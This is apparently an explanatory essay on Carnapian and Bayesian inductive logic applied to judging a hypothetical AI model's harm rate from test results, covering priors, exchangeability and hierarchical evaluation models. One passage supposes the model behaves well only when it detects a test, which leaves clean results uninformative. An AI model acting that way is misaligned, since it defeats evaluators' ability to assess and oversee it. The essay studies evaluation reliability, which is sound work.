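Hilary Putnam raised a more general doubt in 1963. He proved that for any confirmation function a computer could calculate, including c*, there is some regular pattern that a person using the function would never come to accept, even if every observation fitted it. Carnap conceded that whether to accept a hypothesis might have to depend on which hypotheses scientists had thought of. If M gave a harmful answer to exactly every tenth prompt, a person reading the log would soon be able to predict the next harmful answer. But after 100 prompts, c* would give the same probability of a harmful answer, 11/102 or about 11 percent, for both the 101st prompt and the 110th.

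### A forecast without a starting point

Martin and colleagues try to avoid using a prior. For each harm rate M might have, they calculate a score from 0 to 1 for how possible that rate remains after the trials. The score is the probability, if that rate were correct, of getting a result that fits it no better than the actual result does. They measure fit by comparing a result's probability under that rate with its probability under the rate that makes it most probable.

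For example, M might give clean answers in two trials. If its harm rate were 90 percent, two clean answers would have a probability of 0.01 and every other result would be more probable, so the possibility of that rate is 0.01. At a harm rate of 50 percent, two clean answers and two harmful answers each have a probability of 0.25, and one of each is more probable, so the possibility is the sum of the first two, 0.5. A harm rate of 10 percent has a possibility of 1, because two clean answers are the most probable result at that rate.

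These numbers come with a guarantee that c* lacks. Someone who rules out every harm rate whose possibility is 5 percent or less will wrongly rule out the true rate at most 5 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. To forecast the next trial, Martin and colleagues choose the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error the possibilities allow. After two clean trials, this gives 3/4 for another clean one, the same as under c*. For other clean runs of up to 30 trials, their forecast of another clean trial is slightly higher than under the rule of succession and lower than under the formula with λ = 1, which corresponds to a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended. If their forecast also falls between those two for 520 prompts, the probability that M's next answer is harmful lies between 0.10 and 0.19 percent.

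This favours a small λ over a large one, but the forecast still depends on which measure of fit one chooses and how serious one takes an error to be. Martin and colleagues also assume that the trials are independent and alike. They assume that the forecaster knows nothing beforehand, which they call unrealistic. M's developer knows a great deal about earlier models and about how M was trained.

### The next 10,000 prompts

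The next answer is rarely what a developer worries about. M will answer a great many prompts, and the question is whether all of them will be clean. Under c* the answer comes from multiplying the forecasts for one trial after another, each made on the assumption that the trials before it were clean:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After 520 clean answers, the probability that the next 10,000 are all clean is therefore 521/10,521, or about 5 percent. So although the next answer is 99.8 percent likely to be clean, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of the next 10,000 will be harmful. The expected number of harmful answers among them is 10,000/522, or about 19.

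Under c*, a clean record gives only even odds that another run of about the same length will also be clean. For M, the probability that the next 521 prompts are all clean is exactly 1/2. For a 95 percent probability that the next 10,000 are all clean, M would need a record of about 190,000 clean prompts, 19 times the number being predicted.

A single failure sharply lowers forecasts of this kind. If M had done all 20 agent tasks without a breach, c* would give a probability of 21/121, or 17 percent, that it does the next 100 without one. With one breach in the 20, the probability is 3 percent. For the next 1,000 tasks, the breach lowers the probability from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. Carnap noted that a new favourable case raises the confirmation of a law moderately, while an unfavourable one cuts the confirmation of the law for the remaining cases to a small fraction of what it was.

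As m grows, (n+1)/(n+m+1) shrinks towards zero. Carnap accepted that a claim about an infinite series of trials, such as "M never gives a harmful answer to a prompt", has a degree of confirmation of exactly zero, however many clean trials there have been. Many philosophers have seen this as a serious fault in his system, because scientists call the laws of physics well confirmed and don't mean that their probability is zero.

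Carnap answered with the example of an engineer building a bridge. When the engineer calls a law of mechanics very reliable, he means that it will hold for this bridge, or for all the bridges he builds in his lifetime, not that it holds everywhere in space and time. Carnap called the probability that the next case obeys a law the law's instance confirmation. This probability does approach 1 as favourable cases accumulate, and for M and its prompts it is 521/522.

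The reply works for the engineer because the evidence for mechanics is vast and he will build few bridges. M, by contrast, has been tested on 520 prompts and may receive millions more. M's instance confirmation is high, but a developer about to release M has to care about many instances at once.

Jaakko Hintikka (1966) and others built systems in which a universal claim can have a probability above zero, generally by giving it some weight at the start. In a simplified version, suppose the developer gives a probability of 50 percent to "M never gives a harmful answer" and spreads the other 50 percent over the possible records as c* does. A run of 520 clean prompts has a probability of 1/521 under c* and is certain under the universal claim. By Bayes' theorem, the run raises the probability of the universal claim from 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

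That is a suspiciously large increase for 520 prompts. A developer who gave the universal claim a prior probability of only one in a million would end up at 0.05 percent, so the result depends heavily on the prior. It depends just as much on the rival hypothesis. The c* half of the prior includes many records full of harmful answers, which 520 clean prompts easily rule out. If the rival were instead that M gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, a clean run would have a 95 percent probability under the rival, and the universal claim would rise only from 50 to 51 percent. Hintikka's approach allows the universal claim a probability above zero, but 520 clean prompts are still almost no evidence against a rare harm.

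### What the vocabulary does to the forecast

The three-trial example used a language with one property. Suppose the developer also records whether each answer is long or short, which makes four kinds of answer, two of them harmful. Under c*, the probability that the next answer is harmful is (harmful answers so far + harmful kinds)/(trials so far + all kinds). After 520 clean prompts that is (0 + 2)/(520 + 4), or 0.38 percent. This is twice the earlier 0.19 percent, although M has not changed and nobody has found that length is related to harm. With nine such labels instead of one, there are 1,024 kinds and the probability is 512/1,544, or 33 percent.

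Carnap first tried to prevent this by requiring that the language be complete, with a word for every quality that the things it describes can have. No developer could meet that condition for an AI model. By 1963 Carnap had replaced it with the requirement that adding a new family of labels leave existing degrees of confirmation unchanged. Keeping λ at 2 however many labels there are meets this requirement when the new labels describe the length of an answer, and the forecast stays at 1/522.

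The requirement doesn't cover how to divide up a single family, so two people who agree about all 520 answers can still assign different probabilities to harm. The developer could sort clean answers into helpful ones, refusals and requests for more detail, and put all harmful answers under one heading. Harm is then one kind out of four, and at λ = 2 its probability after the 520 prompts is 0.5/522, or 0.10 percent. A critic could put all clean answers under one heading and sort harmful ones into dangerous instructions, insults and leaks of private data. Harm is then three kinds out of four, and its probability is 1.5/522, or 0.29 percent. At λ = 200 the two probabilities are 7 and 21 percent.

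Carnap accepted that a degree of confirmation is always relative to a language, and he regarded the choice of language as a serious problem in applying inductive logic. The most famous illustration is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". The dependence on language matters little when the trials far outnumber λ and harmful answers are common, because the observed frequency then largely determines the forecast. When harms are rare and the trials have produced none, the observed frequency is zero, so the forecast of harm comes entirely from λ and the choice of headings.

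### Trials of M, or M itself?

So far we have treated each of M's answers as an individual in Carnap's sense. His theory allows this because an individual can be an event as well as a thing. But the developer first asked whether M will cause a serious incident after release, and for that question the individuals are AI models.

In a language whose only property is "causes a serious incident", c* gives M a probability of 13/42, or 31 percent, of causing one, based on the invented count of 12 incidents among 40 frontier models. Based instead on the three earlier versions of M, none of which caused an incident, the probability is 1/5, or 20 percent. That estimate is more sensible than the raw share of zero, and c* needs no threshold for how many cases make a statistic reliable.

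Once the language can describe M further, Carnap's theory also determines which models count. If the evidence includes M's own properties, c* uses only the models that share all of them, and a full enough description of M leaves this reference class empty. Suppose the language has words for two facts about M, that it comes from this developer and that it can operate a computer. If M is the developer's first model that can operate a computer, the class is empty and c* gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2, the same value as before any evidence. The calculation leaves out every incident at other companies and every safe release by this one, because each of those models differs from M in at least one respect that the language can express.

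The developer can't avoid this by describing M less fully, because that would break the requirement of total evidence. Carnap treated this requirement as a rule for applying inductive logic, not as part of the logic itself, so 521/522 is calculated correctly even if M has failed other prompts. If the developer had also run 80 prompts that it did not publish, and eight of the answers were harmful, the probability of a harmful next answer would be 9/602, or 1.5 percent. That is about eight times the 1/522 implied by the published results. A reader who sees only the 520 published results can't detect the omission from the calculation.

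Laplace's rule for the odds of another sunrise uses only the number of past sunrises. He knew of this difficulty, and noted that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Similarly, the count of clean prompts leaves out what M's developer knows about M's training, which may be better evidence than the count.

The breach in the agent tasks is also part of the total evidence. The developer could count it as a failed trial like any other. With 1 failure in 540 trials, c* gives a probability of 2/542, or 0.37 percent, that the next trial fails. But because c* treats all trials symmetrically, it gives the same figure for a short question and for a job that runs for hours on a user's computer. If the language has separate words for prompts and jobs, and the developer knows that the next trial is a job, the forecast depends only on the 20 jobs and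 not on the 520 prompts. Carnap worked on reasoning by analogy until the end of his life, partly so that results of one kind could bear to some degree on another.

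## What changes when the tests are of different kinds?

Under Carnap's c*, M's prompts and jobs either count as trials of a single kind or have no bearing on each other. Neither seems right, because an AI model's good behavior in 520 conversations is some evidence of how it will behave in a job on a user's computer, but weaker evidence than good behavior in 520 such jobs would be.

Counting all 540 trials together assumes that they are exchangeable. This implies that, before testing, a record whose only failure is a harmful answer to the third prompt is exactly as probable as one whose only failure is a breach in the third job. Few people would think so, because M answers a prompt in one step but may take a hundred steps to do a job, and it can go wrong at any of them. If M goes wrong at one step in 1,000, it will fail 0.1 percent of the prompts and about 9.5 percent of the hundred-step jobs.

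The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Carnap required symmetry only of individuals with "the same logical nature", and that symmetry would be implausible for objects already known to differ. M's developer knows from the start which trials are prompts and which are jobs, so Carnap's requirement does not apply here.

### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that all probability is degree of belief and that there are no physical chances. He then had to explain why people talk so naturally about an unknown chance, such as M's harm rate. His explanation was what is now called his representation theorem. It shows that if someone regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable, their probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes the trials are independent and have the same fixed but unknown chance of failure, with some weight on each value it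 might have.

The function c* corresponds to spreading that weight evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent. The λ formula with λ = 200 corresponds to putting about 95 percent of the weight on rates between 43 and 57 percent, which is why clean prompts change its estimate so slowly. Statisticians still use weightings of this family. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes one for scoring language models, and its estimates have the same form as Carnap's.

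Exchangeability is also a strong assumption, because by the theorem it commits the developer to a single rate that never changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational degrees of belief should be exchangeable. For example, someone who thinks M might fail at exactly every tenth prompt cares about the order of the results. Schwarz notes that Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey answer this kind of doubt by replacing exchangeability with weaker conditions.

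### Exchangeable within a kind

De Finetti proposed such a condition in 1938, in a paper later translated as *On the condition of partial exchangeability*. Under partial exchangeability, the developer can swap two prompts or two jobs without changing the probability of the record, but swapping a prompt with a job might change it. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review it as the form of exchangeability suited to more structured data.

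A version of the theorem still holds. M now has two unknown rates, one for prompts and one for jobs, and the developer spreads weight over pairs of rates. How much the developer can learn about the jobs from the prompts depends on which pairs get the weight.

Suppose M's harm rate on prompts is either 0.1 or 1 percent and its breach rate on jobs is either 2 or 20 percent, with each value equally likely, so the next job has an 11 percent chance of ending in a breach. After 520 clean prompts, the developer is 99 percent sure that the harm rate is 0.1 percent. The table shows how this changes the forecast for jobs, depending on how likely the developer thought it was beforehand that the two rates match (both low or both high).

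| Prior probability that the rates match | Next job breached, before any test | After 520 clean prompts | Limit after ever more clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 80% | 11% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 11% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The prompts provide no evidence about the jobs at 50 percent but strong evidence at 100 percent, even though the two rates differ by a factor of twenty. So prompts can be good evidence about jobs even if M is not equally safe at both.

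The middle row matters most in practice. The 520 prompts have already lowered the forecast for jobs to 5.7 percent, and a million more would lower it by only another tenth of a percentage point. The remaining doubt is about whether the rates match, and prompts alone can't reduce it. For jobs, a developer who can't run more agent tasks therefore gains almost nothing by adding prompts.

### Pooling M's results or keeping them apart

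At λ = 2, pooling M's 540 trials gives a 0.37 percent probability that the next one fails, whether it is a prompt or a job. Estimating the two kinds separately gives 0.19 percent for a prompt and 9.1 percent for a job. Over the next 1,000 jobs, the pooled estimate implies about four breaches, while the separate estimate implies about 91.

M's record looks like good evidence against pooling. If all 540 trials had the same failure rate, the chance that a single failure would fall among the 20 jobs would be 20/540, or 3.7 percent.

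To see whether the record favours pooling or separate rates, we have to compare how probable the record is under each. Under pooling, c* gives a probability of 1/541 to exactly one breach, and 1/540 of that to a breach in the particular job where it happened, so the record has a probability of 1 in 292,140. With separate rates, c* gives 1/521 to no breaches in the prompts, 1/21 to exactly one breach in the jobs, and 1/20 of that to the particular job, so the probability is 1 in 218,820. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3 in favour of separate rates, which is very weak evidence. It is weak because separate rates also gave probability to many records that did not occur, such as 15 breaches in 20 jobs. The choice between expecting four breaches and expecting 91 therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer believed about prompts and jobs before the tests.

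### Carnap on similarity

Carnap came to think that inductive logic needed a way to represent such beliefs. In *A Basic System of Inductive Logic*, published in two parts in 1971 and 1980, after his death, he placed the possible results of a trial in a space, as one can place colours with orange near red and far from blue. He then added a parameter γ for the width of a result, meaning the share of the space it takes up, and a parameter η for how similar two results are.

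The width γ replaces 1/k in the λ formula, which solves one of the problems with headings. The developer and the critic disagreed earlier only because the critic split harmful answers into three headings. With γ, both get 0.5/522, or 0.10 percent, however they subdivide harmful answers, provided they agree that those answers take up a quarter of the space.

The similarity η addresses a limitation of the λ formula, which leaves out how similar the kinds of answer are to each other. Suppose the developer sorts M's answers into clean, borderline and harmful. With no harmful answers in 520 trials, the probability that the next answer is harmful is 0.13 percent at λ = 2. It stays the same if 100 of the 520 answers were borderline, because the formula depends only on the number of harmful answers and the number of trials. Most people would be more worried by the record with the borderline answers.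 If borderline answers count as similar to harmful ones, they can raise the probability of harm, as a run of orange objects might make one expect a red one.

Several philosophers developed this further. Theo Kuipers let each result add imaginary trials, whose influence fades as real trials accumulate, to the kinds it resembles. Skyrms mixed several Carnapian rules, giving each a prior weight that the evidence could change. In work from 2000, Maher divided the prior between the hypothesis that two properties are statistically independent and the hypothesis that they are not.

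Maher's idea suits M well. "Failed" is independent of "was a job" if prompts and jobs have the same failure rate, so the developer can give some probability to a shared rate and the rest to separate ones. Using the likelihood ratio of 1.3 from above, the forecasts come out as follows:

| Prior probability of a shared rate | Next prompt harmful | Next job breached |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pooled) | 0.37% | 0.37% |
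| 90% | 0.35% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.27% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 8.4% |
| 0% (kept apart) | 0.19% | 9.1% |

The forecasts now lie between the two extremes, which is what we wanted. But the developer had to supply the left-hand column, and the forecast for jobs depends heavily on it.

The main objection to the approach is that one has to know how similar things are before the logic can use the similarity. People can at least report which shades of colour look alike, but it is much less clear how to judge the similarity of AI tests. A prompt asking for help with a cyberattack is similar in subject to a job that involves access to a company's network, but the way M goes wrong in the network job may be closer to the way it goes wrong when summarising harmless documents.

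### Letting the results decide how much to pool

A hierarchical probability model uses the data to estimate how similar the failure rates are across the kinds of test. It treats the rate for each kind as a draw from a common distribution with an average and a spread. If the spread is small, the rates are nearly the same and their estimates should be close together, but if it is large, the estimate for each kind should depend mostly on that kind's own results. The calculation estimates the average, the spread and the separate rates together.

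Statisticians call the result "partial pooling", and they call the movement of each estimate towards the average "shrinkage". Estimates based on few trials generally shrink most. In Maher's version of M's case at 50 percent, for instance, the forecast for jobs falls by 3.7 percentage points, while the forecast for prompts rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

This works well with many kinds of test, because the differences among, say, twenty rates give a fair idea of how much such rates vary. Two kinds give only one difference. Suppose the developer knew both of M's rates exactly and could treat them, on a suitable scale, as two draws from a bell curve. The 95 percent interval for the curve's spread would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed spread. With three kinds it would run from about 0.5 to 6.3 times, and with twenty from about 0.76 to 1.5 times. M's developer is less certain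 than this, because 20 jobs give only a rough idea of the breach rate.

So with two or three kinds of test, the estimate depends mostly on the prior for the spread. A developer who is already confident that the spread is small will get an estimate close to the pooled one, while a developer who expects a large spread will get estimates close to the separate ones. The usual form of the method also assumes that the kinds are themselves exchangeable, as if someone had drawn "fixed prompts" and "agent tasks" at random from a collection of possible tests. Choosing that collection raises the reference class problem again, this time for tests instead of AI models.

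### Hierarchical models on real evaluation data

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the software on ordinary capability benchmarks, so the results concern how often AI models answer correctly rather than how often they do harm.

In one demonstration, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated its success rate at 47 percent for coding (95 percent interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent for reasoning (83 to 85). Pooling every answer would give about 78 percent, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about 66 percent, midway between the rates for the two domains. That is a more sensible summary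 if coding and reasoning matter equally, but neither overall figure describes how well Claude performs in either domain.

Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow and encourage overconfidence. In this example, the error bars differ mainly because they compare 95 percent intervals with standard errors, and one standard error on either side covers only about 68 percent. A conventional 95 percent interval from the same numbers is 44 to 50 percent for coding and 83 to 85 percent for reasoning, almost identical to theirs. Partial pooling could improve little here because each domain had thousands of questions.

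For the same reason, their prior for the spread did little harm. They measured the spread on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success) and expected its standard deviation to be around 0.1 or less. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the odds in two domains would differ by less than a third about 95 percent of the time. Claude's odds of a correct answer were about six times as high in reasoning as in coding, but the data easily outweighed the prior.

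M's 20 jobs could not do so. In M's separate estimates, the odds of failure are 52 times as high for a job as for a prompt, but a prior that narrow would still keep the forecast for jobs close to the pooled 0.37 percent. The prior for the average would instead push the forecast up, because it gives about 95 percent probability to an average between 10 and 90 percent. That range is reasonable for benchmark scores but absurd for the rate at which an assistant gives harmful answers. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, but they don't report how their estimates would change with a wider prior for the spread.

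Their most useful finding for M is that, on most tasks, an AI model either succeeded at every attempt or failed at every attempt. They ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task at various settings, for a total of 11,650 observations. A probability model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that did not.

We learn little more from ten attempts at such a task than from one. If M's 20 agent trials were two jobs run ten times each, the developer would have evidence worth closer to two trials than to 20. So tests can fail to be exchangeable even when they are of the same kind.

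*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that operate a computer, where a single success rate treats every run as an independent coin flip. It proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the score varies by resampling the results many times, drawing whole scenarios first and then runs within each scenario. Resampling only the runs would leave out the differences between scenarios and greatly understate the uncertainty.

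Averaging can also hide where an AI model is weak. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which some AI models led the overall ranking but none was consistently best across scenarios. This is a serious problem for safety because an attacker needs only the scenario where the model does worst.

Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work better when trials are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and reports that, on an agentic benchmark, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can keep an estimate steady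 when data are scarce even if the estimate is wrong.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest judging how similar different tests are by measuring how well results on one predict results on another. They mention predicting red-teaming results from automated tests, and predicting one AI model's abilities from those of another in the same family. For M, the developer would collect results from earlier AI models that had taken both prompts and agent tasks, and check whether the models with clean results on the prompts also had few breaches on the agent tasks. The developer could then use a measured correlation between the two rates instead of guessing how well they match. But the correlation would come from those earlier models, so the developer would still have to judge whether M is enough like them for it to hold.

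## What do Bayesians put in place of a logical measure?

Carnap hoped that logic would settle how much weight each possibility gets, but even his last system left the user to decide how fast to learn and how similar two kinds of test are. Subjective Bayesians stop looking for a logical answer and let M's developer start from any prior that obeys the axioms of probability. The developer must then revise that prior by Bayes' theorem as the test results come in.

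### Betting on M

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the idea in 1926, and de Finetti reached it independently two years later. Both measured a person's degree of belief by bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if M causes a serious incident within a year. If an evaluator would buy the ticket for up to 30 cents and sell it for 30 cents or more, her degree of belief in an incident is 30 percent.

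Such prices can conflict. Suppose the evaluator gives 30 percent to "M's first serious incident this year will be an accident", 20 percent to "it will be a case of misuse", and 40 percent to "there will be an incident of one sort or the other". By her own prices, she should be willing to buy the first two tickets for 50 cents together and sell the third for 40. If there is an incident, she collects a dollar on one of her tickets and pays out a dollar on the one she sold, and if there isn't, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is safe from every Dutch book exactly when her degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, by a theorem named after Ramsey and de Finetti.

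A second betting argument concerns how the evaluator should revise her probabilities after the test. Before the test, she has a probability that M's harm rate is acceptable, supposing all 520 prompts come out clean. Under the rule of conditionalisation, she should adopt that probability when they do come out clean. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to do otherwise. He offers her a series of bets that each seem fair to her when she takes them but together lose her money whatever happens.

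Conditionalisation assumes that she is certain what the result was. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that evidence is often less certain, as when someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and thinks it is green but possibly blue. People who score AI answers often face such cases. Suppose 519 of M's answers were clean and the scorer is 70 percent sure that the remaining one was harmful. In the earlier example, the developer's probability for the higher harm rate was 28 percent after one harmful answer and 16 percent after none. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 16, or about 24 percent.

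A critic can reply that the evaluator could refuse to bet, and that losing money isn't the same as being wrong about M. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) cites a defence that doesn't involve money. The philosopher James M. Joyce and others have argued that degrees of belief that obey the axioms do best on expected accuracy, and that revising them by conditionalisation does too.

None of this determines the evaluator's starting probability. A developer who gives the higher harm rate a probability of 20 percent and a sceptic who gives it 60 percent are both coherent, meaning that no one can make a Dutch book against either. The statistician Leonard Savage denied that this was a defect, arguing in 1954 that his theory already contained every standard of judgement that all reasonable people accept, and that honest people who talk freely may still disagree. His view has some merit in M's case.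 The developer has watched M being trained, and the sceptic may have watched a predecessor go wrong. Each can put that knowledge into a prior, but not into a formula that takes only counts of clean prompts. But a developer who badly wants to release M can put wishful thinking into a prior just as easily, and the axioms don't rule this out.

### Agreement in the long run

Savage also offered a theorem that, under certain conditions, a large enough body of shared evidence will almost certainly bring two people's opinions close together, provided that neither opinion was extreme to begin with. Bayesians call this the "washing out" of the priors, or initial opinions. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a more general version in 1982. If two people give probability zero to the same statements, the distance between their opinions shrinks towards zero as the evidence accumulates.

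The developer and the sceptic are an example of this. Suppose M's true harm rate is the lower one, 0.05 percent, and harmful answers turn up as often as expected at that rate.

| Evidence | Developer's probability for the higher rate | Sceptic's probability for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| 520 prompts, 0 harmful | 16% | 54% |
| 6,000 prompts, 3 harmful | 9% | 37% |
| 22,000 prompts, 11 harmful | 1% | 5% |

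They do end up close together, but only after about 42 times as many prompts as the developer ran. The developer's 520 prompts hardly narrow the gap. Expert red-team campaigns cost more than prompts, and nobody will commission thousands of them before releasing M.

The most practical objection to the merging of opinion is that the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem gives no speed for this, and that it doesn't apply to the disagreements people have over small and medium-sized bodies of evidence. We can work out the speed for two definite harm rates, as in the table, but not for most claims about M. The board has to make its release decision on a particular day, with whatever results it has by then.

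More evidence doesn't always help, either. Gaifman and Snir's theorem assumes that any two possibilities differ somewhere in the data. Suppose the sceptic gives 10 percent to the hypothesis that M behaves well only when it detects a test. If M always detects the tests, that hypothesis predicts the same clean results as the hypothesis that M is safe, and the odds between the two don't change, however many prompts M answers. If the developer had given the sceptic's hypothesis a probability of zero, the theorem wouldn't apply to the developer and the sceptic at all.

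Philosophers also object to the words "almost certainly", which here mean with probability one according to the person's own prior. There may be possible worlds in which her opinions never converge on the truth, but her prior gives them a total probability of zero. John Earman called such results narcissistic for this reason. Gordon Belot has argued that in some problems failure to converge is typical, on a definition of "typical" that uses no probabilities, so a Bayesian is obliged to ignore a real chance of being wrong for ever. Others have replied that his definition has no bearing on probability, and the dispute continues. Mary Hesse's older objection is easier to apply to M. She thought that Savage's assumptions held for tossing coins but not for most scientific reasoning. Running a benchmark of fixed prompts is much like tossing a coin, so the theorem supports much stronger conclusions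 about M's behaviour on those prompts than about what M will do in a company's network next year.

### Can information alone fix the prior?

Objective Bayesians deny that the developer and the sceptic were free to start from different probabilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probability extends logic to cases where our information is incomplete, and that two people with the same information should therefore assign the same probabilities. If one starts at 20 percent and the other at 60, either they have different information and should share it, or one of them has reasoned badly. This is excellent advice for a release board, because it turns a disagreement about numbers into a question about what each side knows.

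But the board still needs a way to turn information into a number. The natural starting point is a prior for someone with no information, and statisticians have several candidates. Three of the best known, applied to M's prompts, correspond to Carnap's formula with λ at 0, 1 and 2. The last row of the table adds an informative prior, for a developer whose experience with earlier AI models seems worth about as much as 1,000 further trials with one harmful answer.

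| Prior | Next answer harmful, after 520 clean | Harm rate is below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| λ = 1 (Jeffreys) | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| λ = 2 (all rates equally likely) | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Informative, 1 harmful in 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.20% |

So three ways of claiming to know nothing about M give three different answers, one of which is that M is perfectly safe. If M had given 50 harmful answers, the three results would have been nearly the same. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this difficulty for events that haven't happened yet, and recommends not pretending to know nothing. A developer who knows something about similar systems should include that knowledge in the prior and show it. For M, that means choosing which earlier AI models the 1,000 imaginary trials should represent, which is the reference class problem again.

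Harold Jeffreys, who proposed the prior in the second row, also wanted evidence to be able to support a universal law, so he put half of the prior on the law being exactly true and spread the other half evenly over all the rates. For "M never gives a harmful answer to a prompt", this is the same calculation as in the simplified version of Hintikka's system, and it gives the claim a probability of 99.8 percent after 520 clean prompts. Costa, who defends Jaynes, objects that the data give no reason to put half of the prior there.

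Costa also rejects a recent proposal to speak of "confidence" instead of probability. Under its formula, a clean run of any length, even a single answer, gives full confidence that M will never do harm, and the first harmful answer reduces that confidence to zero. Costa objects that such a rule specifies when to act as if a claim were true and how often people would be right if they followed it repeatedly, but not how strongly to believe the claim in a single case.

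His own answer is that induction consists in keeping one's beliefs coherent as information comes in. That is a fair account of how to revise an opinion about M, but it can't decide between the developer at 20 percent and the sceptic at 60 percent, because both already have coherent beliefs.

### Three measures of support

People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on how much a test result adds. For that they need a measure of incremental support, and there are several. Write h for the safety hypothesis and e for the evidence. Three common measures are:

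- the difference, P(h given e) − P(h)
- the log ratio, log [P(h given e) / P(h)]
- the log-likelihood ratio, log [P(e given h) / P(e given not-h)]

The third measure has the safety hypothesis, h, in the numerator. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds on h after the evidence to the odds before. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit of support doubles the odds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace this measure to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used it for codebreaking in the Second World War.

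The three always agree on whether a result supports h, counts against it or does neither. They don't agree on how much. Compare a result that raises the probability that M is safe from 0.90 to 0.99 with one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.50:

| Change in probability | Difference | Log ratio | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | log 1.1 = 0.14 bits | log 11 = 3.46 bits |
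| 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 | log 5 = 2.32 bits | log 9 = 3.17 bits |

The second result gives far more support on the first two measures and slightly less on the third. The first result raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11, while the second raises them from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. But a probability of 0.90 has little room left to rise, so even a very good test can't add much to it.

For judging a test, the log-likelihood ratio has the clear advantage that it depends on the test and the two hypotheses, not on how probable each reader thought safety was beforehand. If a test has a likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of safety, someone who began at 0.90 goes to 0.99, someone who began at 0.01 goes to 0.10, and someone who began at 0.50 goes to 0.92. The difference is 0.09 for the first two people and 0.42 for the third. The log ratio of final to starting probability also varies, from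 0.14 bits for the first person to 3.3 for the second. The log-likelihood ratio is the same for all three. The log-likelihood ratios of independent results also add up, whereas the differences in probability don't.

This works cleanly only when each hypothesis is a single harm rate, such as 0.1 or 0.05 percent. If "not safe" covers every rate above some limit, the probability of a clean run given "not safe" depends on how likely each of those rates is, so a prior is needed again.

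Philosophers have not settled on one measure. In 1999 Branden Fitelson pointed out in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* that many arguments in the field hold on some measures and fail on others, often without anyone having noticed that they assumed a particular measure. Brössel went further in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, finding that no single measure makes all the important arguments valid. Easwaran (2011) reports in *Bayesianism II* that David Christensen concluded we should keep several measures, because they capture different comparisons people make.

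Bloomfield and Rushby, who write for engineers, are relaxed about which measure to use. They expect the measures to agree in practice because engineers look for strong evidence. They also see some value in asking assessors for the different judgements that the measures require. To use Good's measure, an assessor has to estimate how likely the same test result would be if the system were *unsafe*, which people easily forget to consider. Given the table above, I am less confident that the measures will agree, because they disagree when developers start out fairly sure that their system is safe, as developers usually do.

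### What 520 clean answers are worth

Kaur applies the log-likelihood ratio to safety tests in a preprint from July 2026. Kaur is the sole author and works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. Kaur describes the paper's mathematics as elementary, which makes it easy to check.

Let p_u be a harm rate that would make M unsafe and p_s one that would be acceptable. At the rate p_u, M answers one prompt cleanly with probability 1 − p_u, and n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ. The same reasoning gives (1 − p_s)ⁿ for the acceptable rate. Dividing the first by the second, with the unsafe rate on top, gives

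likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, this gives the earlier ratios of 0.07 for 1 percent against 0.5 percent and 0.77 for 0.1 percent against 0.05 percent. A clean result therefore provides 3.78 bits of evidence for the acceptable rate in the first case, but only 0.375 bits in the second.

In 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would give about 5.2 harmful answers, and a model with a rate of 0.5 percent about 2.6, a difference of 2.6. If both rates are ten times lower, the expected numbers are 0.52 and 0.26, and the difference is only 0.26. When rates are low, a test with no harmful answers gives evidence for the lower rate, and the amount in bits is about 1.44 times this difference. The developer therefore needs ten times as many prompts to get the same evidence about a harm that is ten times rarer.

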